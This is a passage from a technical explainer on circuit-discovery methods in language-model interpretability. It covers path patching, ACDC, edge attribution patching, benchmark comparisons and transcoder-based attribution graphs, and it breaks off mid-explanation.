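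Many current models complicate this because several heads share one set of keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model with 1,152 heads, in which each set of keys serves four heads. Changing a shared key would affect all four, so the patch changes it for only one head.

### Whether to freeze the MLP layers in between

Step 4 holds every component between sender and receiver at its original output. Wang and colleagues held only the attention heads fixed and recomputed the MLP layers, so their "direct" path from a head to the logits includes every route that passes only through MLP layers. For a head in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 blocks, seven MLP layers lie between its output and the logits. The signal can pass through or skip each one, so a single test covers 2⁷ = 128 routes.

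In the small example, patching head → logit with the MLP layer recomputed gives −5, the same as activation patching. This includes the MLP layer's contribution of 3, which is attributed entirely to the head. Freezing the layer gives −2 and separates the two routes, but a head that acted only through the MLP layer would then score 0. Freezing therefore works only if the researcher then treats the MLP layers as receivers.

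In newer models, paths from attention to MLP layers carry much of the signal for at least one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) patched early attention outputs in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. This changed how strongly the final residual stream favoured refusal. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change, while resetting a matched set of later attention outputs removed much less.

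At the other extreme, some researchers freeze nothing. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of heads this way and notes that the scores include paths through any components in between, so a high score doesn't establish that two heads communicate directly. Results from two path-patching studies are comparable only if both froze the same kinds of components.

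### The greater-than circuit

The example about the war comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). It is still one of the clearest demonstrations of path patching through MLP layers, though GPT-2 is now an old model. The researchers generated 10,000 sentences with different nouns, centuries and start years. On average, GPT-2 gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. As counterfactuals, the researchers changed the last two digits of each start year to 01. A component that normally favours endings above 32 should then favour endings above 01, many of which are wrong for the original sentence.

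They worked backwards from the logits. The paper numbers blocks from 0, so MLP 11 is the last MLP layer.

1. **Logits.** The largest direct contributions came from MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in block 9. But an MLP layer at the end of the sentence can't look back at the start year, so some head had to bring it there.
2. **MLP 11.** This layer depended mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
3. **MLP 10.** Its output reaches the logits directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both routes for each sender. MLP 10 depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
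4. **MLP 9.** This layer depended on MLP 8 and the head in block 9.
5. **MLP 8.** This layer depended on six heads in blocks 5 to 8.

If Hanna and colleagues had stopped after the first step, their circuit would have contained only one attention head.

The heads in the circuit attend from the end of the sentence to the start year, and their outputs, decoded through the unembedding matrix, favour that year. For a war that began in 1732, they promote "32", which the task counts as wrong. The heads supply the number that the MLP layers need for the comparison, but someone who studied the heads alone could conclude that they work against the right answer.

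The decoded outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after the start year. MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the war can last. MLP 8 shows no such pattern, and patching its two kinds of route separately explains why:

| MLP layer | Drop from patching its direct path to the logits | Drop from patching its paths through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
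| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 affects the output logits mostly through later layers, while MLP 10 affects them mostly directly. MLP 11 has no later layers after it, so it can only affect the logits directly.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentence to the circuit's paths and the 01 version to the rest of the model. Valid endings led invalid ones by 72.7 points, about 89% of their lead in the full model. When the researchers swapped the two inputs, invalid endings led by 36.6 points.

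This first circuit began at the heads, so the researchers patched the heads' queries, keys and values to extend it back to the tokens. Counterfactual values destroyed the behaviour, while counterfactual queries and keys lowered the partial circuit's performance by 15%. The values came mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first block, all at the position of the start year, and these depended on the year's embedding. The extended circuit scored 71.5 points. Its queries still received the original sentence, so the researchers had not traced what makes the heads attend to the year.

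The full path runs from the embedding of "32" through the early MLP layers at that position, then through the heads to the end of the sentence, and finally through the late MLP layers to the logits.

Hanna and colleagues also patched the direct path of each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons. Patching most of them had almost no effect. No single neuron can make the comparison, because its coefficient only scales a fixed pattern of preferences over the possible endings, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of greater-than.

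The circuit shows where the comparison happens, but it is less clear how the MLP layers do it. The model seems to depend little on the ordering of their inputs by year, although that ordering is clear. When the researchers removed the linearly readable year information from the heads' outputs, the lead of valid endings only fell to 64.7 points. The model also uses this circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts later years. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is something between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

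### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied the task with two names, in which the model reads, for example, that Mary and John went to the store and then has to complete "John gave a drink to". The smallest GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Path patching again led backwards from the output, this time from head to head:

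- **To the logits.** This step found the three name mover heads and two heads that push against the name they attend to.
- **To the name movers' queries.** Four heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These heads attend to the second "John".
- **To those four heads' values.** Heads at the second "John" signal that the name has occurred before. Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads that attend to the token after it.
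- **To the induction heads' keys.** Previous-token heads mark the token that follows the first "John".

The four heads in the second step pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal was reversed or, for the name, replaced with an unrelated one. They found that the lead in logits was approximately

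$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore mattered more than twice as much. An ordinary list of heads and links would not have revealed this.

The complete circuit has 26 heads, including the eight backup heads. It kept 87% of the lead when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by their averages.

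All 26 components are attention heads, whereas the greater-than circuit depends on MLP layers. The tasks partly explain this difference, because copying a name requires moving information, while comparing years requires computing something new. The method also contributes, since Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact and recomputed them inside each path. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the others together reversed the model's preference, to −1.1 logits. It is therefore safer to conclude that heads move most of the information in this task than that MLP layers aren't needed.

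Automated searches in newer models find many more MLP layers in circuits. Li and Subramani searched for circuits in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using six tasks, including indirect object identification. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the components but made up to 41% of a circuit. The exact shares are uncertain because the searches used two fast approximations to patching, which often disagreed about which components belong in a circuit.

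### Path patching in newer models

The same backward search works on larger models. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, applied it to Gemma-2 9B. Their prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model should infer the pattern and answer 7. The counterfactual prompts contained the same sums with correct answers, so patching traced only the extra "+1".

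With the logits as the receiver, ten heads had a noticeable effect. Some were in the last two layers and mostly attended to the current token. Others attended from the final equals sign to the answers in the earlier examples. The researchers then patched the values of this second group and found a third group, which attends from each example's answer to the equals sign before it. They propose that the third group detects the mismatch between the expected answer and the given one, and that the second group carries the resulting "+1" to the new sum. This resembles an induction head, except that the model copies an operation instead of a token.

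When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their values from correct sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. To see what the second group's outputs do, the researchers added the outputs of those six heads and three weaker ones to unrelated prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=". One head promoted the next number, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits. Together, the nine outputs had the effect of adding one. The three groups also appeared in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although the evidence for the final group in Mistral was weaker.

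Researchers have also applied path patching to hybrid models, which combine attention layers with other kinds of layer. *The Key Handoff* (2026) ran two tests on a set of eight heads in Nemotron-H after an intervention that changed what the model looked up. Passing on only the changes in those heads reproduced nearly the whole effect. Holding the heads at their original outputs while everything else changed removed most of the effect. In Nemotron-3 Nano, part of the effect survived the second test because a later attention layer can still read the altered stream.

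## Searching for paths automatically

When researchers trace a path by hand, they test the senders for one receiver, choose the important ones and repeat. Automated methods do the same for the whole model, usually by scoring or removing edges. An edge is the link from one component's output to one input of a later component.

### The number of edges

In the smallest GPT-2, an attention head can read the embedding and the outputs of all 13 components of every earlier block, each separately through its query, key and value. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges when the connections into the MLP layers and the logits are included. Testing one edge exactly requires running the model on every prompt in the dataset, so testing every edge on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs.

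The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. By the same rule, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks of 32 heads, has about 1.6 million edges, and each run takes far more compute.

### Greedy removal with ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the manual search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC measures changes in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

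1. Start with a graph $H$ that contains every edge, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go through the components from the logits back to the embeddings.
3. For each edge into a component, replace what the edge carries with its value on a counterfactual prompt.
4. If this raises the divergence between the full model and $H$ by less than $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC runs the model on the prompts once for each edge it tests, which means up to about 32,000 runs for the smallest GPT-2. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand.

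Removed edges stay removed, so each test runs on a model that already lacks them, and the order of the tests can affect the result. Suppose two heads supply the same signal and either one is enough. ACDC removes the edge from whichever head it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the edge from the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

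The results also depended heavily on the choice of metric and counterfactual. On the task with two names, ACDC missed the heads that push against the correct name when the metric was the difference in logits. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds, which also leave many more edges in the circuit.

### Estimating every edge from a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with a single estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ as

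$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L.$$

Here $z_u$ is the sender's output on the original prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ describes how fast the loss $L$, usually the task metric with its sign reversed, changes as the receiver's input changes. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original are enough to compute these values for every edge.

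The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change. This assumption fails for the earlier memory with coefficient 0.4 (0.2 from the embedding, 0.9 from head A, 0.8 from head B, bias −1.5). The memory is on, so the gradient is 1, and the estimated effect of removing head A is −0.9. The true effect is −0.4, because the ReLU stops the coefficient at zero.

The opposite error occurs when a memory is off. If the bias were −2.0, the sum would be −0.1, and both the coefficient and the gradient would be zero. A counterfactual that raised head A's term to 1.5 would switch the memory on with a coefficient of 0.5, but EAP's estimate would still be 0.

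Saturated attention causes the same problem. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has a score 4.6 higher, so it gets 99% of the attention. If an earlier component added 6 to that difference, removing the component would change the difference to -1.4 and lower the attention weight to about 20%. But the softmax is almost flat near 99%, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 6 percentage points. A linear score can therefore almost entirely miss a component that determines where a head attends.

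Syed and colleagues checked the approximation on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Still, EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, since the estimates can rank edges usefully even when their sizes are wrong. The researchers recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

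### Averaging the gradient

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov reduced the problem of flat gradients by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, the score in EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

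The paper uses $m = 5$, so the method takes five backward passes instead of one. It also works with KL divergence, which plain EAP can't use because the divergence and its gradient are both zero when the model runs unchanged on the original prompt.

If only head A faded out while head B stayed, the average gradient would give exactly −0.4 for the example memory. But EAP-IG blends the whole prompts, so both heads fade together. Suppose neither head writes anything on the counterfactual, and both fade in proportion to the blend:

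| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removing this head alone | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| EAP | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| EAP-IG with very many steps | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | −0.36 | −0.32 |

With very many steps, the two scores add up to the full coefficient, but each score is only about half the effect of removing its head. Using five steps happens to give scores closer to the true effects here, because the memory is on at two of the five points.

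On six tasks in the smallest GPT-2, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits that Hanna and colleagues built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

Other researchers change the backward pass instead. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes it account for interactions between inputs. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues also used their frozen-nonlinearity rules to score edges between whole heads and MLP layers, and reported that they worked well there too.

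### Information flow routes and learned masks

Information flow routes, a method Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, keeps an edge if the sender's output vector closely resembles the receiver's input vector, on the assumption that the sender then supplied much of that input. It uses no gradients or counterfactual prompts. Because it measures contribution rather than causal effect, a component that writes the same large vector on every prompt can still score highly.

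Learned masks give each edge a number between 0 and 1. The edge carries its original value at 1, the counterfactual value at 0, and a blend in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the model's output the same, while a penalty pushes them towards zero. The researcher then rounds them to get a circuit. Since the mask changes many edges at once, this method can find heads that are useful only as a pair.

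This flexibility may make mask learning somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. When Conmy and colleagues ran the searches on a network with reset weights as a control, mask learning could partly fit even that network.

Most mask methods also need a new training run for each circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this by learning one score $s_i$ per edge or component and drawing a random budget $k$ at every training step. The mask is

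$$\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k),$$

with $c_k$ chosen so that the values $\alpha_i$ add up to $k$. The scores therefore have to work for every budget, and they give a single ranking in which each smaller circuit is part of the larger ones. Training older mask methods at enough sizes for a comparison cost about 50 times as much.

### Why good edges may not form good paths

The highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another. A component with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only counterfactual input, so its outgoing edges can't carry information about the original prompt. An edge into a component with no outgoing edges can't affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore selected edges with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top scores, and then repeatedly deleted both kinds of useless edge.

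Two connected edges may carry unrelated signals. Suppose a head strongly affects MLP layer 9, and MLP layer 9 strongly affects the logits. The head may activate one memory in the layer while a different memory affects the logits. Both edges would correctly get high scores, but no important path runs through both. The same can happen across a dataset if one edge matters on half the prompts and the other edge matters on the rest. Path patching can show whether the path matters, because it changes the signal along the complete chain.

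### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared the main methods on the task with two names, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For a circuit $C$, a model $N$ and the difference $m$ between the logits of the original answer and the counterfactual answer, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

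where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced by its counterfactual value. A circuit with $f = 1$ matches the full model. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One summary score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model. These are some of the CMD scores, where 0 is best:

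| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
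| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The missing entries are cases where a method needed too much time or memory. EAP-IG performed best on average. Scoring whole components worked poorly because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges, needed or not. Information flow routes usually beat random edges, but not in either Llama column.

Exact patching scored surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps partly because Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for it. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of each edge alone, while the benchmark removes most edges together, and separate effects may not add up, as with heads A and B.

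By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the method's circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. The method is good at finding edges that promote the answer, but the score doesn't show that its circuits reproduce the model's computation.

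Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and also note that CPR depends mostly on very large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 once the circuit includes everything. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the unit.

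They also compared how the methods rank individual components. The weaker gradient methods gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's for attention heads but clearly different ones for MLP layers. Exact patching and the stronger gradient methods ranked the MLP layers much as Matryoshka Attribution did. One would expect this if thresholds in MLP layers distort simple gradients, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

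Exact greedy removal may still be worth the extra computation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which classify images. It treated all the heads in a block as one receiver to reduce the number of edges. The resulting circuits had about a tenth as many edges as those from EAP-IG at similar accuracy. Repeated searches for the same image class gave overlapping but not identical circuits. Nobody has yet shown an advantage of that size over EAP-IG in a large language model, where patching every edge takes much more computation.

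### Which edges carry an anchoring effect

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) applied EAP-IG to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They gave Qwen and Llama models 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that included a low or high number. The control prompt had a string of X's instead. The metric was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matched the irrelevant number.

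The circuits that EAP-IG found had CPR scores between 0.92 and 0.97, while circuits of whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. These scores can't exceed 1, unlike the benchmark's, because the researchers capped faithfulness at 1. The top 5% of edges for low numbers and the top 5% for high numbers overlapped by about two-thirds, and each set worked nearly as well for the other kind of number.

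Edges between attention heads make up 95–96% of all edges in these models but only about 68–80% of the top 5%. Edges that involve an MLP layer are heavily over-represented. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B with high numbers:

| Edge | Share of all edges | Share of the top 5% | Fraction of such edges in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to attention | 95.7% | 80.3% | 4% |
| MLP to attention | 3.0% | 11.7% | 20% |
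| Attention to MLP | 1.1% | 6.5% | 31% |
| MLP to MLP | 0.03% | 0.5% | about 80% |

The last column is calculated from the number of heads and blocks in the model. The model has only 496 edges that connect one MLP layer to another, and the circuit includes roughly four-fifths of them. Because these edges make up a small share of all the selected edges, Owusu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers contribute mainly through their links with attention. But the small share is weak evidence that the edges are unimportant, since there were so few to select.

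MLP layers may also be over-represented simply because the edges between them carry more, and edges that carry more tend to score higher. An edge between two MLP layers carries the combined output of thousands of memories, whereas an edge between heads carries one head's output to a single query, key or value.

Further training sometimes changed the circuits. In the base Qwen model, the low-number circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 with 5% of the edges. Faithfulness fell to 0.29 when the researchers replaced those edges with the ones that ranked highest in the version trained to follow instructions.

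### Every component as a lookup

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that produces complete paths instead of separate edges. It treats heads and MLP layers as the same kind of lookup, $\phi(S)\,U$. The scores $S$ measure how well the input matches each entry, $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $U$ contains the values that the component sums using those weights. The entries are prompt positions for a head and memories for an MLP layer.

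The algorithm, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients:

1. Freeze all the weights $\phi(S)$ and give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the answer's logit.
2. Divide a component's credit among its entries according to how much each one contributed to the output.
3. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced the match. For a head, send a third each through the query, key and value.
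4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

Each unit of credit passes through a particular memory or attended position, so the method doesn't join two edges just because they meet in the same MLP layer. It can also start from any head or MLP layer instead of the logit.

But it doesn't remove the problem with thresholds. UNPACK leaves out biases, so it splits the example memory's credit in the ratio 0.2 to 0.9 to 0.8 and gives head A 47% whatever the bias is. With a bias of 0, removing head A would reduce the coefficient by 47%, but with a bias of −1.5 it reduces the coefficient to 0.

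Chen and colleagues tested the paths on the task with two names in GPT-2. For three connections that path patching had established, UNPACK found the right kind of sender in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. This ranking excluded the first block, whose heads get high credit on every prompt. UNPACK also identified the right input, ranking the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name first among senders to the name movers' queries but only tenth among senders to their keys.

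To separate such constant credit from credit that depends on the task, the researchers compared these prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. Most of the known senders appeared much less often in the prompts without a repeated name. This check needs a counterfactual prompt, which the method was meant to avoid, and Chen and colleagues had no suitable one for the greater-than task. Listing the paths also takes a lot of computation in deep models, so the algorithm drops any branch with very little credit and can miss an effect spread over many weak paths.

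### Training models with fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to search. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished models and trained them further to use fewer attention links, meaning links from one token position to another within a head. They added a gate to each link that is either open or closed, and open with probability

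$$P(\text{open}_{ij}) = \text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j).$$

A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, whereas an ordinary softmax gives every position at least a little attention. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. If the loss goes above the limit, the procedure puts more weight on prediction and less on closing gates.

| | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
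|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so the models gave the correct next token roughly 2% and 4% less probability on average. The sparse OLMo model also largely kept its performance on standard tests.

The circuits became much smaller. For a task in which GPT-2 continues a repeated string of letters, explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all the tasks, Draye and colleagues needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links. They ranked components by simple one-at-a-time patching, so the gain came from the model, not a better search.

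The drawback is that the circuits belong to the retrained model, which makes similar predictions to the original but may reach them differently. A circuit in the sparse version is therefore only a hypothesis about the model people use. If the small loss in performance is acceptable, it makes more sense to deploy the sparse model itself. The method also leaves the MLP layers dense. Draye and colleagues suggest combining it with sparse weights or similar changes elsewhere in the network, and leave open whether training with sparse attention from the start would give simpler circuits.

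## Tracing through MLP layers with transcoder features

Treating a whole MLP layer as one unit is too coarse to show how a path runs through it, and most single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

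A transcoder is a much wider network that imitates an MLP layer using features that are rarely active and usually easier to interpret. Researchers replace all the MLP layers with trained transcoders, then trace paths from feature to feature.

### What a transcoder learns

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed this way of tracing circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to get around a problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector inside the model as a sum of a few interpretable features. It can list the features before and after an MLP layer, but the earlier features affect the later ones through all the layer's neurons, each with its own threshold. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt, but not whether it does so on every prompt or whether English surnames also activate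 that later feature.

A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

This is the same form as an ordinary ReLU layer. Each feature has an encoder vector, which does the job of a memory's key, and a decoder vector, which does the job of its value. The feature's activation $z_i$ corresponds to the coefficient. The differences are that a transcoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, and that training keeps most of them at zero. The loss is

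$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

The first term penalises a wrong output, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Now take a feature $s$ in one layer and a feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token position. The direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

$$z_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t),$$

where $d_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$ (leaving normalisation aside). Only $z_s$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is a virtual weight that anyone can compute from the transcoders alone. If $s$ has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.5, $s$ adds 1.5 to the input of $t$. If an attention head carries the signal from another position, the head's attention weight and OV matrix enter the product as well.

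Researchers can also compare the encoder vectors with token embeddings. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP layer, the best-matching tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could identify it as a detector of mostly Polish surnames without running the model on any text.

In a blind test on a 410-million-parameter model, 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features showed a clear pattern, which is roughly a tie. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) made a stricter comparison using a model with known value vectors. The transcoder's vectors were clearly closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 versus 0.465 for the autoencoder's, but still well short of an exact match.

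### Features that write to many layers

A per-layer transcoder reads and writes at a single layer. Graphs built from per-layer transcoders often contain long chains of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one chain had seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. This is likely because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to read it.

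Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, merge such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

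Here $a^\ell$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Keeping only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ gives a per-layer transcoder.

All layers train together, on the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big),$$

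where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ control how strongly training discourages active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A Haiku transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

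The extra decoders make training compute-intensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) made the method practical for academic groups with an open library. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

### Building an attribution graph

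An attribution graph covers one prompt and usually one predicted token. The steps are as follows:

1. **Run the model.** Save its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs on the prompt.
2. **Substitute features.** Put the transcoder's active features in place of the MLP layers.
3. **Add error nodes.** At each layer and position, add the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output, as a constant.
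4. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** Hold both at their saved values. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.
5. **Compute the edges.** The nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits.
6. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer.

After step 4, the substitute (called the local replacement model) has exactly the same activations and logits as the real model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match by correcting every difference, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

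The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is the activation of $s$ times the virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of the contributions from every route from $s$ to $t$ that runs only through the residual stream and frozen heads. For a cross-layer feature, it includes the decoder vectors for all the layers in between. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any bias. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

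One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D, and features for "Analytics" lead to features that promote an A in second place. Both sets of letter features feed features that promote "DA" and then "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of a word's features in the real model, the features for its initial became weaker. "National" has little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain because attention patterns are held fixed.

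Features rarely correspond exactly to the concepts a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes", which makes the diagrams readable but depends on the researcher's judgement.

A graph of Haiku adding 36 and 59 shows why a calculation can need intermediate steps. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so a single feature can't reliably detect that two digits add to 5 if each digit contributes separately. If it is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, because the inputs for the second pair of sums have the same total as those for the first. Haiku instead uses lookup features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which then activate features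 for a sum ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct because a separate path carries the approximate size of the sum.

The same construction works outside text-only models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built such graphs with per-layer transcoders for a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images as input, and *DifFRACT* (2026) did the same for a model that generates images.

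### Adding up influence over all paths

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strength of every path from each node to the answer. Consider a graph with three nodes: one embedding, one feature and one logit. The edges are:

- embedding to feature: 2
- embedding to logit: −1
- feature to logit: 3

First take absolute values, then divide the edges into each node by their total. The feature has only one input, which gets a weight of 1. The logit's inputs have sizes 1 and 3, so they get 0.25 and 0.75. With rows for the receiving node and columns for the sending node, in the order embedding, feature, logit, the matrix is

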